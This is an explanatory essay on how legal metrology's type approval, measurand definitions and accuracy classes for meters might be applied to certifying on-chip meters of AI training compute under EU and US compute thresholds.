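# Legal metrology type approval as a model for certifying AI compute meters

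## How meters get legal status, and why AI compute might need one

Legal metrology is the set of rules and controls for measurements in trade, taxation, safety and enforcement. It determines which electricity meters a utility may bill from, which fuel dispensers a filling station may sell through and which breath analysers the police may rely on in court. Its central step is type approval, a decision that an instrument's design meets the legal requirements, made after examining specimens and documents. Since 2024, a few legislatures have attached legal duties to the amount of computation used to train an AI model. No approved instrument measures that amount, and the figure comes from the company that trained the model.

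Legal control of meters exists because two parties with opposed interests often have to rely on one reading. A household gains if its electricity meter runs slow and the utility gains if it runs fast, but both settle the bill on the same reading, and the household at least has no practical way to repeat the measurement. BIPM and OIML's *National Metrology Systems*, a brochure from the two intergovernmental organisations for measurement, gives the further examples of a litre of petrol, a milligram of medicine and the blood alcohol level of a machine operator. The blood alcohol test sets a citizen against the state, and a reading over the limit leads to a sanction. A legal measurement of training compute would be closer to this test than to the electricity bill, because its purpose would be to show whether the total had passed a limit.

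Legal control covers an instrument's whole life. Before a meter goes on sale, an examining body tests specimens of the design, reviews the documents and approves the type. Each unit the factory makes is then checked for conformity and given a mark or certificate, a step called verification. Once meters are in use, officials carry out surveillance by inspecting instruments in the field and looking for products that should not be on the market. The work is split this way mostly because of cost, since a laboratory can spend weeks testing one design with climate chambers and interference generators but cannot do the same for a million copies of it.

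### Who does what in Europe

The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), set up by treaty in 1955, writes model rules. Each of its Recommendations covers one category of instrument, such as water meters. Member states undertake to implement Recommendations as far as they can, but a Recommendation binds manufacturers only once a state puts it into national law. The OIML also publishes Documents, which are only informative. One of them, *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), known as D 31, advises committees on what to require of a meter's software when they draft Recommendations. The OIML's certification system lets test reports from one country support an approval in another.

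In Europe, the binding rules are in the European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), the Measuring Instruments Directive or MID. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *EU rules ensuring that measuring instruments are accurate*, it covers meters for water, gas, electricity and heat, along with fuel dispensers, automatic weighing instruments, taximeters and exhaust gas analysers. (Ordinary shop scales have a separate directive.) The MID sets "essential requirements", which mostly concern performance and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. An instrument is presumed to conform if the manufacturer follows a harmonised European standard or an OIML text that the EU has recognised, but the manufacturer may also prove conformity another way. Member states still decide whether a given measurement task needs legal control, and where they require it, only conforming instruments may be used.

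An essential requirement can be very general. WELMEC, an association of the legal metrology authorities of the EU and EFTA countries, writes the guides that turn such requirements into things an examiner can check. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) gives an example of a general requirement from the MID, which requires manufacturers to identify and secure any software that is critical to how the instrument measures. WELMEC calls its guides "purely advisory", but presents them as its considered view of best practice. It substantially rewrote the software guides in 2026, and suggests that examiners who have trouble with the new versions use the 2025 guide during an 18-month transition period.

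Meters are examined by notified bodies, organisations that an EU state has designated to assess conformity under the directive. A certificate from any of them gives access to the whole EU market, so a weak notified body in one state affects all the others. In the 2014 text, the EU acknowledged that its earlier criteria for these bodies had not produced uniformly high performance, and it tightened them. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for conformity throughout, on the reasoning that it knows the design and production process best. National authorities police the market and can act against importers and distributors as well as manufacturers. In serious cases, penalties may be criminal.

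### The route in the United States

The United States ratified the OIML treaty in 1972 but has only partly implemented the Recommendations, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its *International Legal Metrology FAQs*. Weighing and measuring instruments used in trade must instead meet NIST's Handbook 44, a code that the states adopt into their own law. The National Type Evaluation Program, under the National Conference on Weights and Measures, examines designs against the handbook and issues certificates of conformance. State and local inspectors then test individual scales and pumps where they are used. The programme does not accept an OIML certificate as the basis for its own, although it will use OIML test results for load cells, the force sensors inside scales. A company that sells the same scale in Europe and the United States should therefore expect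 to need two approvals. Most household electricity meters come under state utility commissions, which have their own rules.

### One electricity meter, from design to replacement

Suppose a manufacturer designs a household meter for the European market, with a processor, a display and a radio link. It writes the technical documentation and a risk assessment, then submits the design to a notified body for type examination, which the European Union labels module B. The notified body checks that the readings stay within the maximum permissible errors, including in heat, cold and electromagnetic interference. These errors are the largest deviations from a reference value that the rules allow. The notified body also examines the software, as closely as the meter's risk class requires. WELMEC uses risk classes to set how much protection and scrutiny an instrument needs. If the design passes, the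 notified body issues a certificate for the type.

Once production begins, the manufacturer has to show that each meter matches the approved type. Under module D, the manufacturer tests its own meters, while the notified body assesses and monitors the factory's quality system. Under module F, the European Union's product verification alternative, the notified body tests either every meter or a statistical sample. Each meter then receives the CE mark and the letter M, with the last two digits of the year and the notified body's number. The manufacturer must keep the documentation for ten years after the meter goes on the market.

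After the utility installs the meter in a cellar, it is mostly subject to national law, because the MID governs instruments that are new to the market. National rules set how long a meter may serve before it, or a sample of its batch, must be tested. A technician who opens the case has to break a seal. The meter's event log records new software sent over the radio link, and after some updates the utility must have the meter verified again. If the authorities find a fault in the type itself, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall the meters. Otherwise the meter stays in use until its legal term ends or a test shows that its errors exceed the permitted limits. The utility then replaces it with another that has been through the same steps.

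### Laws that turn on training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers commonly use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) warns against confusing this total with FLOP/s, the speed at which a processor works; the two differ as kilowatt-hours differ from kilowatts. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A chip that sustains 40% of that speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

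Lawmakers set thresholds on such totals, and models above them face further duties or scrutiny. Heim defends this practice by arguing that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and that developers can estimate it before training starts, at little cost. Heim concedes that the link between compute and risk is the most controversial part of the argument, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance.

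Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption puts the model in the systemic-risk category, which requires its provider to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission may also amend the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing the figure.

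A 2023 executive order set the first US threshold, a federal one, by requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The same figure and wording survive in state law. The Californian act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by that threshold and counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification towards it. Of the state laws, only California's is already in operation at the end of 2026. New York's uses the same number and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026, also at 10^26. Its act's new feature, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety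 Law* (2026), is a yearly audit of the developer's compliance by an independent third party. The act takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the audit duty begins only in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

### Who supplies the number

All of these laws rely on developers to calculate their own compute. In the EU, a provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to determine whether a model meets it. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that providers may estimate compute from their hardware, by tracking their chips, or from the model's architecture,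 as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% and they record how they made it. The Commission's new power to evaluate models does not obviously help to verify these estimates, because a finished model's capabilities are poor evidence of how many operations went into it.

California requires even less. The act obliges developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the required contents include the release date and supported languages but not a compute figure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's general approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The act does not yet provide for such checks on compute, but it leaves room for them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend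 whether to update the definition of a frontier model and consider whether outsiders could determine that a model is covered.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure or to show that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. Outside estimates are also hard to make. Heim observes that researchers used to publish their training compute but now often keep it private for competitive reasons, so the available figures for well-known models are guesses of varying quality. Cloud companies' billing records of chip-hours could serve as a cross-check, but each company's records cover only its own business and miss developers that own their chips.

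Nobody has shown that developers misreport, and at present they may have little reason to. A developer far above the 10^26 threshold gains nothing by understating its total. The incentive would be stronger for a company near the threshold, or if governments imposed more than paperwork on companies that cross it, such as a licence requirement or a cap. Utilities and their customers have a similar incentive every month because the meter reading determines the bill, which is why their meters are under legal control.

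AI chips already contain performance counters, which are something like meters. These hardware registers count events, such as instructions or active cycles, so that engineers can tune and debug their programs. Ansari, drawing on an analysis by the research organisation RAND, reports that the H100 has counters for several quantities, including floating-point operations, memory accesses and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to measure compute on the chip, but Ansari rates it the weakest option against an adversary. The counters are accessible through firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, and their designers did not intend them to resist tampering. A compute meter in the legal sense would include the counter and the firmware, log and interface that report computation for a legal purpose. Ansari says this sort of on-chip metering still needs research and development,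 and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it, with a further 4 years for the chips to become widespread.

The OIML's definition of measurement includes the "counting of entities", so a device that counts operations is not excluded in principle, but it falls outside every category in the MID. The people with most to gain from a low reading may also own the building that houses the chip. Electricity meters have the same weakness because they sit on the customer's premises, and legal metrology has had a long time to work out how to deal with it. An examiner might be able to certify a chip counter as a notified body certifies an electricity meter, with an approved design, a check on each unit and inspection in the data centre, but would first have to know exactly what the counter is supposed to count.

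## Defining the quantity to be measured

Before a laboratory can find a meter's error, it needs to know which quantity the meter is supposed to measure, called the measurand. The OIML defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value, so two laboratories that define the measurand differently will find different errors in the same meter. The OIML's definition of measurement also presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result. Electricity, fuel and mass all have such descriptions, and each includes a choice that physics does not determine.

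### Energy, fuel and mass

The MID defines an active electrical energy meter as a device that measures the active electrical energy consumed in a circuit. "Active" excludes energy that only flows back and forth between the supply and an appliance, which happens when alternating current and voltage are out of step. For a steady supply, active energy is voltage times current times time, multiplied by a power factor between 0 and 1. A motor that draws 10 amperes at 230 volts with a power factor of 0.8 uses 1.84 kWh in an hour. Without the power factor, the result would be 2.3 kWh. The MID also sets the minimum and maximum current between which its permitted errors apply.

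Fuel is harder, because its volume depends on temperature. Petrol expands by roughly 0.1% per degree Celsius, so 1,000 litres at 25 °C shrink to about 990 litres at 15 °C with no petrol lost. The difference is about twice the error that the MID allows a fuel dispenser. A measuring system may therefore report either the volume at the temperature of delivery or a volume converted to a reference temperature, often 15 °C, and the buyer needs to know which. Conversion requires a temperature sensor and data on how the product expands, and both become part of the meter. If a volume conversion device is outside its operating range, WELMEC expects it to stop adding to the converted total, although it may keep a separate total for that period. Some systems report mass instead of volume, and *Dynamic measuring systems for liquids other than water* (2021), GSO's edition of an OIML text for the Gulf states,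 covers both quantities.

A shop scale senses force, and gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, so the manufacturer or installer has to adjust the scale for where it will be used. Air also lifts the load slightly. By convention, a scale shows the mass of reference weights, with a density of 8,000 kg per cubic metre, that would balance the load in air of a standard density. A kilogram of water therefore reads about one gram light on a perfect scale, and this does not count as an error because the convention is part of the definition of what the scale measures.

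### The measurement chain and traceability

Once the quantity is defined, an examiner must decide which parts of the instrument the law should control. WELMEC suggests imagining a "measurement chain", the path from the physical quantity to a displayed result with a value and a unit. Everything that contributes to this path, directly or indirectly, is legally relevant. In an electricity meter, the chain includes the sensor, the processing software, the calibration factors, the storage and the display. Examiners may ignore the rest, as long as it cannot improperly influence the measurement.

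The purpose of the reading affects which components and processing steps belong to the chain. WELMEC gives the example of a voltmeter that also shows the date and time for the user's information. The clock doesn't affect the voltage reading, so it is not legally relevant. If a meter charges different prices by day and night, however, the time helps determine the bill, so the clock is subject to legal control. The OIML illustrates the same point with a sensor that delivers a raw counter value of 12. This value can be used for billing only after later steps attach the unit kWh, a date and a customer's name.

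In a compute meter, the measurement chain would start at the chip's arithmetic circuits, which would signal each instruction to a hardware counter. Firmware would then multiply the instruction count by the number of operations per instruction. A single matrix instruction can perform thousands of operations, so this multiplier would matter as much as a calibration factor does in an electricity meter. The log and interface that report the total would also be legally relevant.

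A legal reading should also be traceable, meaning that a documented, unbroken series of comparisons links the instrument to a recognised reference, with a stated uncertainty at each step. A manufacturer tests a household meter on a bench, a laboratory checks the bench against a better meter, and the series ends at national standards for electrical units and time. There is no comparable laboratory standard for operations. As the OIML's definition allows for counting, a natural reference would be a task whose number of operations anyone can work out on paper. This is the idea behind reference workloads, but people will get the same number only if they agree on what counts as one operation.

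### Counting a matrix multiplication

AI training consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix produces mn results, each a sum of k products. Each result takes k multiplications and, if the sum starts from zero, k additions, so the usual rule gives 2mkn FLOP. However, chips normally carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add. A counter that rises by one for each multiply-add would show mkn.

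Suppose m is 8,192 and k and n are both 4,096, a plausible size for one step in a language model. The usual rule gives 2.75 × 10^11 FLOP and the other gives 1.37 × 10^11. The difference between them is about 50 times the error of a counter that is off by 1%, which would be less than 3 × 10^9 FLOP. For a whole model, a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP under the usual rule is well above the EU threshold, but the same computation counts as 7 × 10^24 under the other rule, which is below it.

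A counter's reading may also differ from the formula's result because the counter records every operation the chip executes, whether or not the calculation needs it. Matrix software works in blocks of fixed size. If the blocks are 128 columns wide, the software has to pad a matrix of 4,100 columns with zeros to reach 4,224, which adds 3% to the work. Strassen's method, published in 1969, reduces the work by up to an eighth because it multiplies two matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight, and the result is the same apart from rounding. For a law that uses compute as a sign of capability, the operations that the training method needs are arguably the better quantity, but a counter can record only the operations that took place.

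The definition must also specify how to count low-precision operations. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers use the shorter formats where the lower precision is acceptable. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a developer could halve the total for a training run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If all formats count equally, the switch doesn't change the total, but an estimate based on chip-hours will be wrong by about a factor of two if it uses the speed for the wrong format.

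The US thresholds include integer operations, while the EU's does not. Heim recommended the neutral word "operations" so that a change of number format could not take a model outside the law. Taken literally, though, the US wording would also include the integer arithmetic a chip uses to compute memory addresses, which the usual formulas for training compute ignore.

Sparsity, meaning that many of the numbers are zero, creates a similar gap. Some chips can skip half of the multiplications if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and Nvidia's highest advertised speeds include the skipped operations. An estimate based on those speeds could be twice the number of operations executed. Many large models also use only some of their parameters, the numbers learned in training, to process each piece of text. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, a formula based on all of them will give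 roughly ten times the true number of operations.

### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission (2025) settled some of these questions for general-purpose models. It counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. The Commission does not say how to count a multiply-add, but both methods it describes follow the usual rule of counting it as two operations.

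The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, the peak speed and the average utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true utilisation were 35%, the total would be 30% lower, a difference equal to the whole error margin that the Commission allows.

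For large dense language models, the Commission approximates training compute as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, when the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), and about four when the training program works out corrections (the backward pass).

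This formula leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of text the model handles at once. The Commission treats them as negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of that length in tokens, a condition practically every language model meets. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 scaling-laws paper it cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, instead compares the width of the model's layers with a twelfth of the text length. By that paper's formula, a model with layers 4,096 wide and a text length of 131,072 tokens would perform more than twice as many omitted operations as operations the Commission's formula counts.

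The Commission uses "training compute" for two quantities that differ in scope. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it is cumulative and as a general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. When a developer merges existing models, the compute used to train each of them also counts.

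The count excludes evaluations, safety tests, and experiments that help only through what people learn from them. Providers may also leave out the training of a parent model whose outputs teach the new one, and of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. The count also excludes the recomputation of activations, the intermediate results that a developer may discard to save memory and calculate again later. The list leaves open whether to count the work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier save.

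A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, illustrates how much these rules matter. One trillion of the tokens are synthetic, selected by the developer from 10 trillion that a model of the same size generated. Generating them took about two operations per parameter for each token.

| What the total includes | Total (FLOP) | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
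| Training and all generated data, under the Commission's rule | 1.1 × 10^25 | above |
| The same, if the developer makes the synthetic data public | 9.0 × 10^24 | below |
| Training and only the selected synthetic data | 9.2 × 10^24 | below |
| Training alone, with each multiply-add as one operation | 4.5 × 10^24 | below |
| Training alone, with all activations recomputed and counted | 1.2 × 10^25 | above |

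Heim was not much troubled by such differences in 2024. No standard method existed, but training compute was growing by orders of magnitude, so exact accuracy seemed unimportant. Heim would have counted only pre-training, the long first stage on general data, because companies fine-tune the same base model many times for different customers and would otherwise have to measure and report again each time. This makes sense if the threshold only picks out models for a closer look, but it is less convincing for a model near the threshold, where a legal meter would be most useful. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the need for standardised methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures.

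A chip could not measure the Commission's quantity even with a complete set of counting rules. The same multiplication may count in a training run and not in an evaluation. When a developer generates synthetic data, discarded samples count if the developer uses others from the batch, but not if the experiment fails and the developer discards them all. When the chip performs the operation, nobody may know yet whether it will count. The OIML's definition of measurement excludes "nominal properties", which have no size, such as blood group, and whether an operation belongs to training is a nominal property.

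A quantity that a laboratory could test would have to depend more directly on what the chip does. One candidate is the number of multiplications and additions, counted separately, that the matrix circuits of one identified chip execute between two readings, at any precision and including padding and recomputation. The count would miss work done elsewhere on the chip, but that work would run several times more slowly. This quantity resembles the volume of fuel at the temperature of delivery, while the Commission's training compute resembles the volume converted to 15 °C. But a fuel meter measures the temperature needed for the conversion, whereas an inspector converting a chip's reading would need to know what each piece of work was for, and would mostly have to ask the developer.

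### From one chip to a training run

The thresholds apply to a model, which may have been trained on tens of thousands of chips. Adding up every reading in a data centre would overstate the model's total if some chips were serving users or training other models. Under WELMEC's general guidance, data from an instrument with several sensors must identify each sensor, but this would not show which chips had worked on the same model.

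*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, gives the example of a hypothetical developer with its own data centre. The developer claims to use 20% of its compute for training and 80% for serving users, when it is using the whole facility for one large training run. A cloud provider might notice how closely the chips are connected, but the developer could also split the run into stages and describe them as unrelated runs.

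Petrie and Aarne propose attaching the count to the data. Each chip would have an "Interlock", a device between the chip and the network that a separate guarantee processor controls. They assume that the Interlock already has an up-to-date count of its own chip's FLOP, based on performance counters, the programs the chip runs or its power use. The system would then add the counts of other chips whenever their work could have influenced the data.

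The operator first switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each chip's Interlock then gives itself a new session ID and sets its counter to zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its Interlock puts its entire FLOP log in front of the data. The log lists every session that could have affected the data, with a FLOP count for each. The receiving Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log and keeps the higher count for sessions already listed.

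Each log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. If A performs another 500 and sends data again, B replaces its 2,000 entry for A with 2,500. B can keep just the higher number because a session's counter only rises, so each reading includes the earlier ones.

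The log is fairly small. A session ID takes 16 bytes and the FLOP count 12, enough for numbers up to about 8 × 10^28. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log with a million sources would need roughly 30 MB. A full record of the computation would be far larger. They expect each chip to produce about 10 KB of it per second, or 10 GB per second for a million chips. They consider 30 MB insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically send each other, but a 1 MB message would carry a log 30 times its own size. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips if necessary.

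If a chip keeps computing while it sends a long message, work done after the log has gone out could influence the end of the message. The Interlock would therefore add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the message if the chip exceeded that allowance. The resulting error stays fixed from message to message because receivers keep the highest value instead of adding the values together.

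Data from outside the cluster is a more serious problem. A developer could train a model elsewhere, import the result as ordinary "data" and restart the FLOP count from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". They propose logging the amount of incoming data with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would let an auditor later confirm what the data was. Alternatively, the system could accept only data that had existed for some time. They calculate that if each run were capped at 10^26 FLOP and the delay were three months, a developer restarting from saved results would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder parallel runs that exchange results. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, as long as the log kept a running total.

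This design would measure a different quantity from the Commission's. It counts all work that could have influenced the final data, so the log would include the training of an auxiliary model that sent scores to the main model from within the same cluster, although the Commission excludes that training. The log would also include recomputation if the chip's own counter did. In other cases the log would be too low. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning. If a chip produced only rejected samples and sent none of them, the log would omit its work, but the Commission would count that work if the developer trained on other samples from the same batch.

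Legal control would also have to cover more than the chip. In the OIML's electricity example, the sensor's port number is at first an internal detail, but it becomes part of the measurement result once it links the reading to a particular customer. The session IDs and the record of messages would link a chip's reading to a model in the same way. An examiner would therefore have to approve the Interlock and its log together with the counter, and each session ID would have to identify a chip that had passed verification.

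## Accuracy classes and permitted errors

No meter is exact, so a law that relies on a measured quantity needs a limit on how far a reading may be from the true value. In legal metrology, the limit comes from an accuracy class, a label that stands for a set of maximum permissible errors. The manufacturer declares the class and marks it on the instrument, and the examiner looks up the permitted errors for that class. Errors are usually given as a percentage of the reference value. If a test bench delivers 100 kWh and a meter shows 101.5 kWh, the meter's error is +1.5%.

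### From a class to a number

The European Union has three accuracy classes for household electricity meters, A, B and C, of which C is the most accurate. The permitted error is larger in heat and cold, and for class C also at low load. The OIML's Recommendation for electricity meters, R 46 (2012), uses the same letters and adds a stricter class D. The table gives the limits for single-phase meters, in per cent, plus or minus. "Normal load" runs from the transitional current, which the manufacturer declares, up to the meter's maximum current. "Low load" lies between the declared minimum current and the transitional current.

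| Rule and conditions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MID, 5 to 30 °C, normal load | 3.5 | 2 | 0.7 | – |
| MID, 5 to 30 °C, low load | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | – |
| MID, −10 to 5 °C or 30 to 40 °C, normal load | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | – |
| MID, −25 to −10 °C or 40 to 55 °C, normal load | 7 | 3.5 | 1.3 | – |
| MID, −40 to −25 °C or 55 to 70 °C, normal load | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | – |
| OIML R 46, reference conditions, normal load, power factor 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
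| OIML R 46, reference conditions, low load, power factor 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

A class B meter may be off by 2% under the MID and by 1% under R 46, but the two limits cover different sources of error. The R 46 base limit applies in laboratory conditions where only the load changes, with a separate allowance for each outside influence. The MID limit covers the load and all the influences together. The examiner varies each factor separately and combines the resulting errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

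Suppose a class B meter is exactly at the OIML's limit for four effects: 1% from the load, 0.7% from the voltage, 0.5% from the mains frequency and 0.9% from a temperature 18 degrees away from the reference. These errors add up to 3.1%, but the square root of the sum of their squares is 1.6%, so the meter is within the European Union's 2% limit. Combining the errors this way assumes that the effects are independent and will rarely all shift the reading in the same direction.

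*Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026), which member states must apply from October 2028, leaves the MID's figures for electricity meters unchanged. It also brings electric vehicle charging points under the MID. For these, the EU has adopted the OIML's method, with base limits of 2%, 1% and 0.5% for classes A, B and C at normal load.

National law determines which class a customer gets. A member state that requires metering in homes must accept class A meters, although it may require class B for specified purposes. For shops and light industry, the corresponding classes are B and C. The OIML similarly recommends at least class B for customers who use more than 5,000 kWh a year, since the same percentage error involves more money when a customer buys more electricity.

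Fuel dispensers have a simpler label, because the class number is the permitted error as a percentage. Under R 117, the Recommendation for liquids other than water, the OIML (2019) puts ordinary dispensers in class 0.5, so a sale of 40 litres may be off by up to 0.2 litres. The OIML also sets smaller limits for the components: 0.3% for the meter, 0.2% for a device that converts the volume to a reference temperature, and 0.05%, a tenth of the whole limit, for the calculator.

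A percentage limit alone would be too strict for small sales, where a few drops matter, so each dispenser also has a minimum measured quantity and should not normally be used to deliver less. For a dispenser with a minimum of 5 litres, the permitted error is never less than 0.05 litres, which is 1% of a 5-litre sale and 0.5% of a 10-litre sale. Above 10 litres, the ordinary percentage applies.

Most shop scales are in class III of R 76, OIML's *Non-automatic weighing instruments* (2006). Their error limits are expressed in verification scale intervals, written e, instead of percentages. In this classification, the size of the interval represents absolute accuracy and the number of intervals represents relative accuracy (GSO training slides, 2012).

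| Instrument | Applies to | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel dispenser, class 0.5 (R 117) | complete system, 2 litres or more | ±0.5% |
| Fuel dispenser, class 0.5 (R 117) | meter alone, 2 litres or more | ±0.3% |
| Shop scale, class III (R 76) | loads up to 500 e | ±0.5 e |
| Shop scale, class III (R 76) | loads over 500 e and up to 2,000 e | ±1 e |
| Shop scale, class III (R 76) | loads over 2,000 e and up to 10,000 e | ±1.5 e |

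On a scale with 5-gram intervals, the reading may be off by 2.5 grams for 100 grams of saffron, or 2.5%, and by 7.5 grams for 15 kilograms of potatoes, or 0.05%. A shopkeeper who sells saffron therefore needs a finer scale. Automatic scales that weigh packages on a belt are allowed an extra half interval of error in each load range, if they belong to the corresponding class in the MID.

These limits apply to new instruments. R 76 doubles them once a shop scale is in use, because otherwise slight wear would force owners to adjust their scales constantly. The OIML lets national authorities set the in-service limits for electricity meters. Fuel dispensers must meet the same 0.5% limit at the first verification and at later ones. A digital counter has no bearings or springs to wear out, so a compute meter's errors would more likely come from new software than from wear, and looser in-service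 limits would be hard to justify.

### Operating conditions and disturbances

A class applies only within the instrument's rated operating conditions, the range of loads and surroundings that the manufacturer specifies as normal, and its permitted errors apply throughout that range. An influence quantity is anything that affects the result other than the quantity being measured, such as temperature. For an alternating-current meter, the normal range must include at least voltages within 10% and frequencies within 2% of their reference values.

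An influence quantity outside the range is treated as a disturbance, and the examiner applies a different limit, the critical change value, which is the size of change in the result that the rules consider undesirable. For a class B electricity meter, it is 2% for magnetic fields and radio interference, and 4% for fast bursts on the supply line. After a momentary disturbance, the meter must return to its normal accuracy with its stored data intact. The energy total of a single-phase meter for 230 volts and 60 amperes may not change by more than about 0.014 kWh, roughly what a kettle uses in 25 seconds.

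If a disturbance pushes a fuel dispenser's error past the critical change value, the dispenser may save the last good result and cut off the flow. Utilities can't cut off a household's electricity this way, so the OIML does not count a fault against an electricity meter if the meter detects the fault and records its duration and the energy registered during it. The same approach would suit an AI chip, since a developer would not accept a meter that halted a month-long training run.

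The main influence quantities for a compute meter would probably be the number format, the shape of the matrices and the clock speed. Temperature would matter less directly, because a hot chip slows its clock, which affects an estimate based on time and speed but not a circuit that counts instructions. The manufacturer could specify a minimum measured quantity, as well as the formats and the smallest matrices for which the stated accuracy holds. A minimum of five minutes' work on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed would be about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold.

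### Errors that favour one party

A manufacturer could cheat while keeping every meter within its permitted error. If a utility bought a million class B meters that all read 1.9% high, each would pass its test. If each meter served a household that used 3,500 kWh a year, each household would pay for an extra 67 kWh a year, and the utility would bill for 67 million kWh that it never supplied. To prevent this, the European Union requires that electricity meters "shall not exploit the MPEs [maximum permissible errors] or systematically favour any party". The same rule covers gas meters, heat meters and fuel dispensers.

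When flow or current is outside the controlled range, no percentage limit applies to a utility meter's errors, but they must not be "unduly biased". The European Union does not define how much bias is undue. At very low voltage, however, the rules deliberately favour the customer. Below the rated voltage, the MID caps errors in the utility's favour at 10%. The OIML's limits for voltages under 80% of nominal run from +10% to −100%, which allows a meter to stop counting altogether.

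With a compute meter, the two parties would be the developer and the regulator. The chip's manufacturer sells to the developer, so commercial pressure would favour a low reading. Slightly lowering the firmware multiplier that converts instructions into operations would be enough to produce one. A test of one chip couldn't tell deliberate bias from ordinary error, so an examiner would have to average the error across many chips and many kinds of work.

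### Estimating utilisation from a chip's counters

The best public evidence on the accuracy of existing counters comes from Nvidia, which wanted to find waste in its own data centres. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses two readings that Nvidia's monitoring software already collects to estimate how hard AI chips were working. Only about 20% of the workloads in the company's fleet reported their own efficiency, and getting the rest to do so would have meant changing each program.

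One of the readings, tensor pipe activity, is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix circuits are busy. The other is the clock frequency, which the chip varies to control power and heat. The formula is:

utilisation = tensor pipe activity × (clock frequency ÷ maximum clock frequency)

If the matrix circuits of an H100 are busy for 60% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,525 MHz out of a possible 1,830 MHz, utilisation is 50%. Multiplying utilisation by the peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, gives about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second. Multiplying that rate by time would give the total number of operations.

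Pedersen and colleagues first tested the formula on single matrix multiplications, for which anyone can calculate the true number of operations. They ran 500 multiplications of random shapes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, each for five minutes. They compared the formula's estimate with the number of operations the mathematics requires, divided by the time taken. The estimate was usually too high, because the activity counter includes padding. They then used a profiling tool to count the operations the chip executed, and corrected for the padding.

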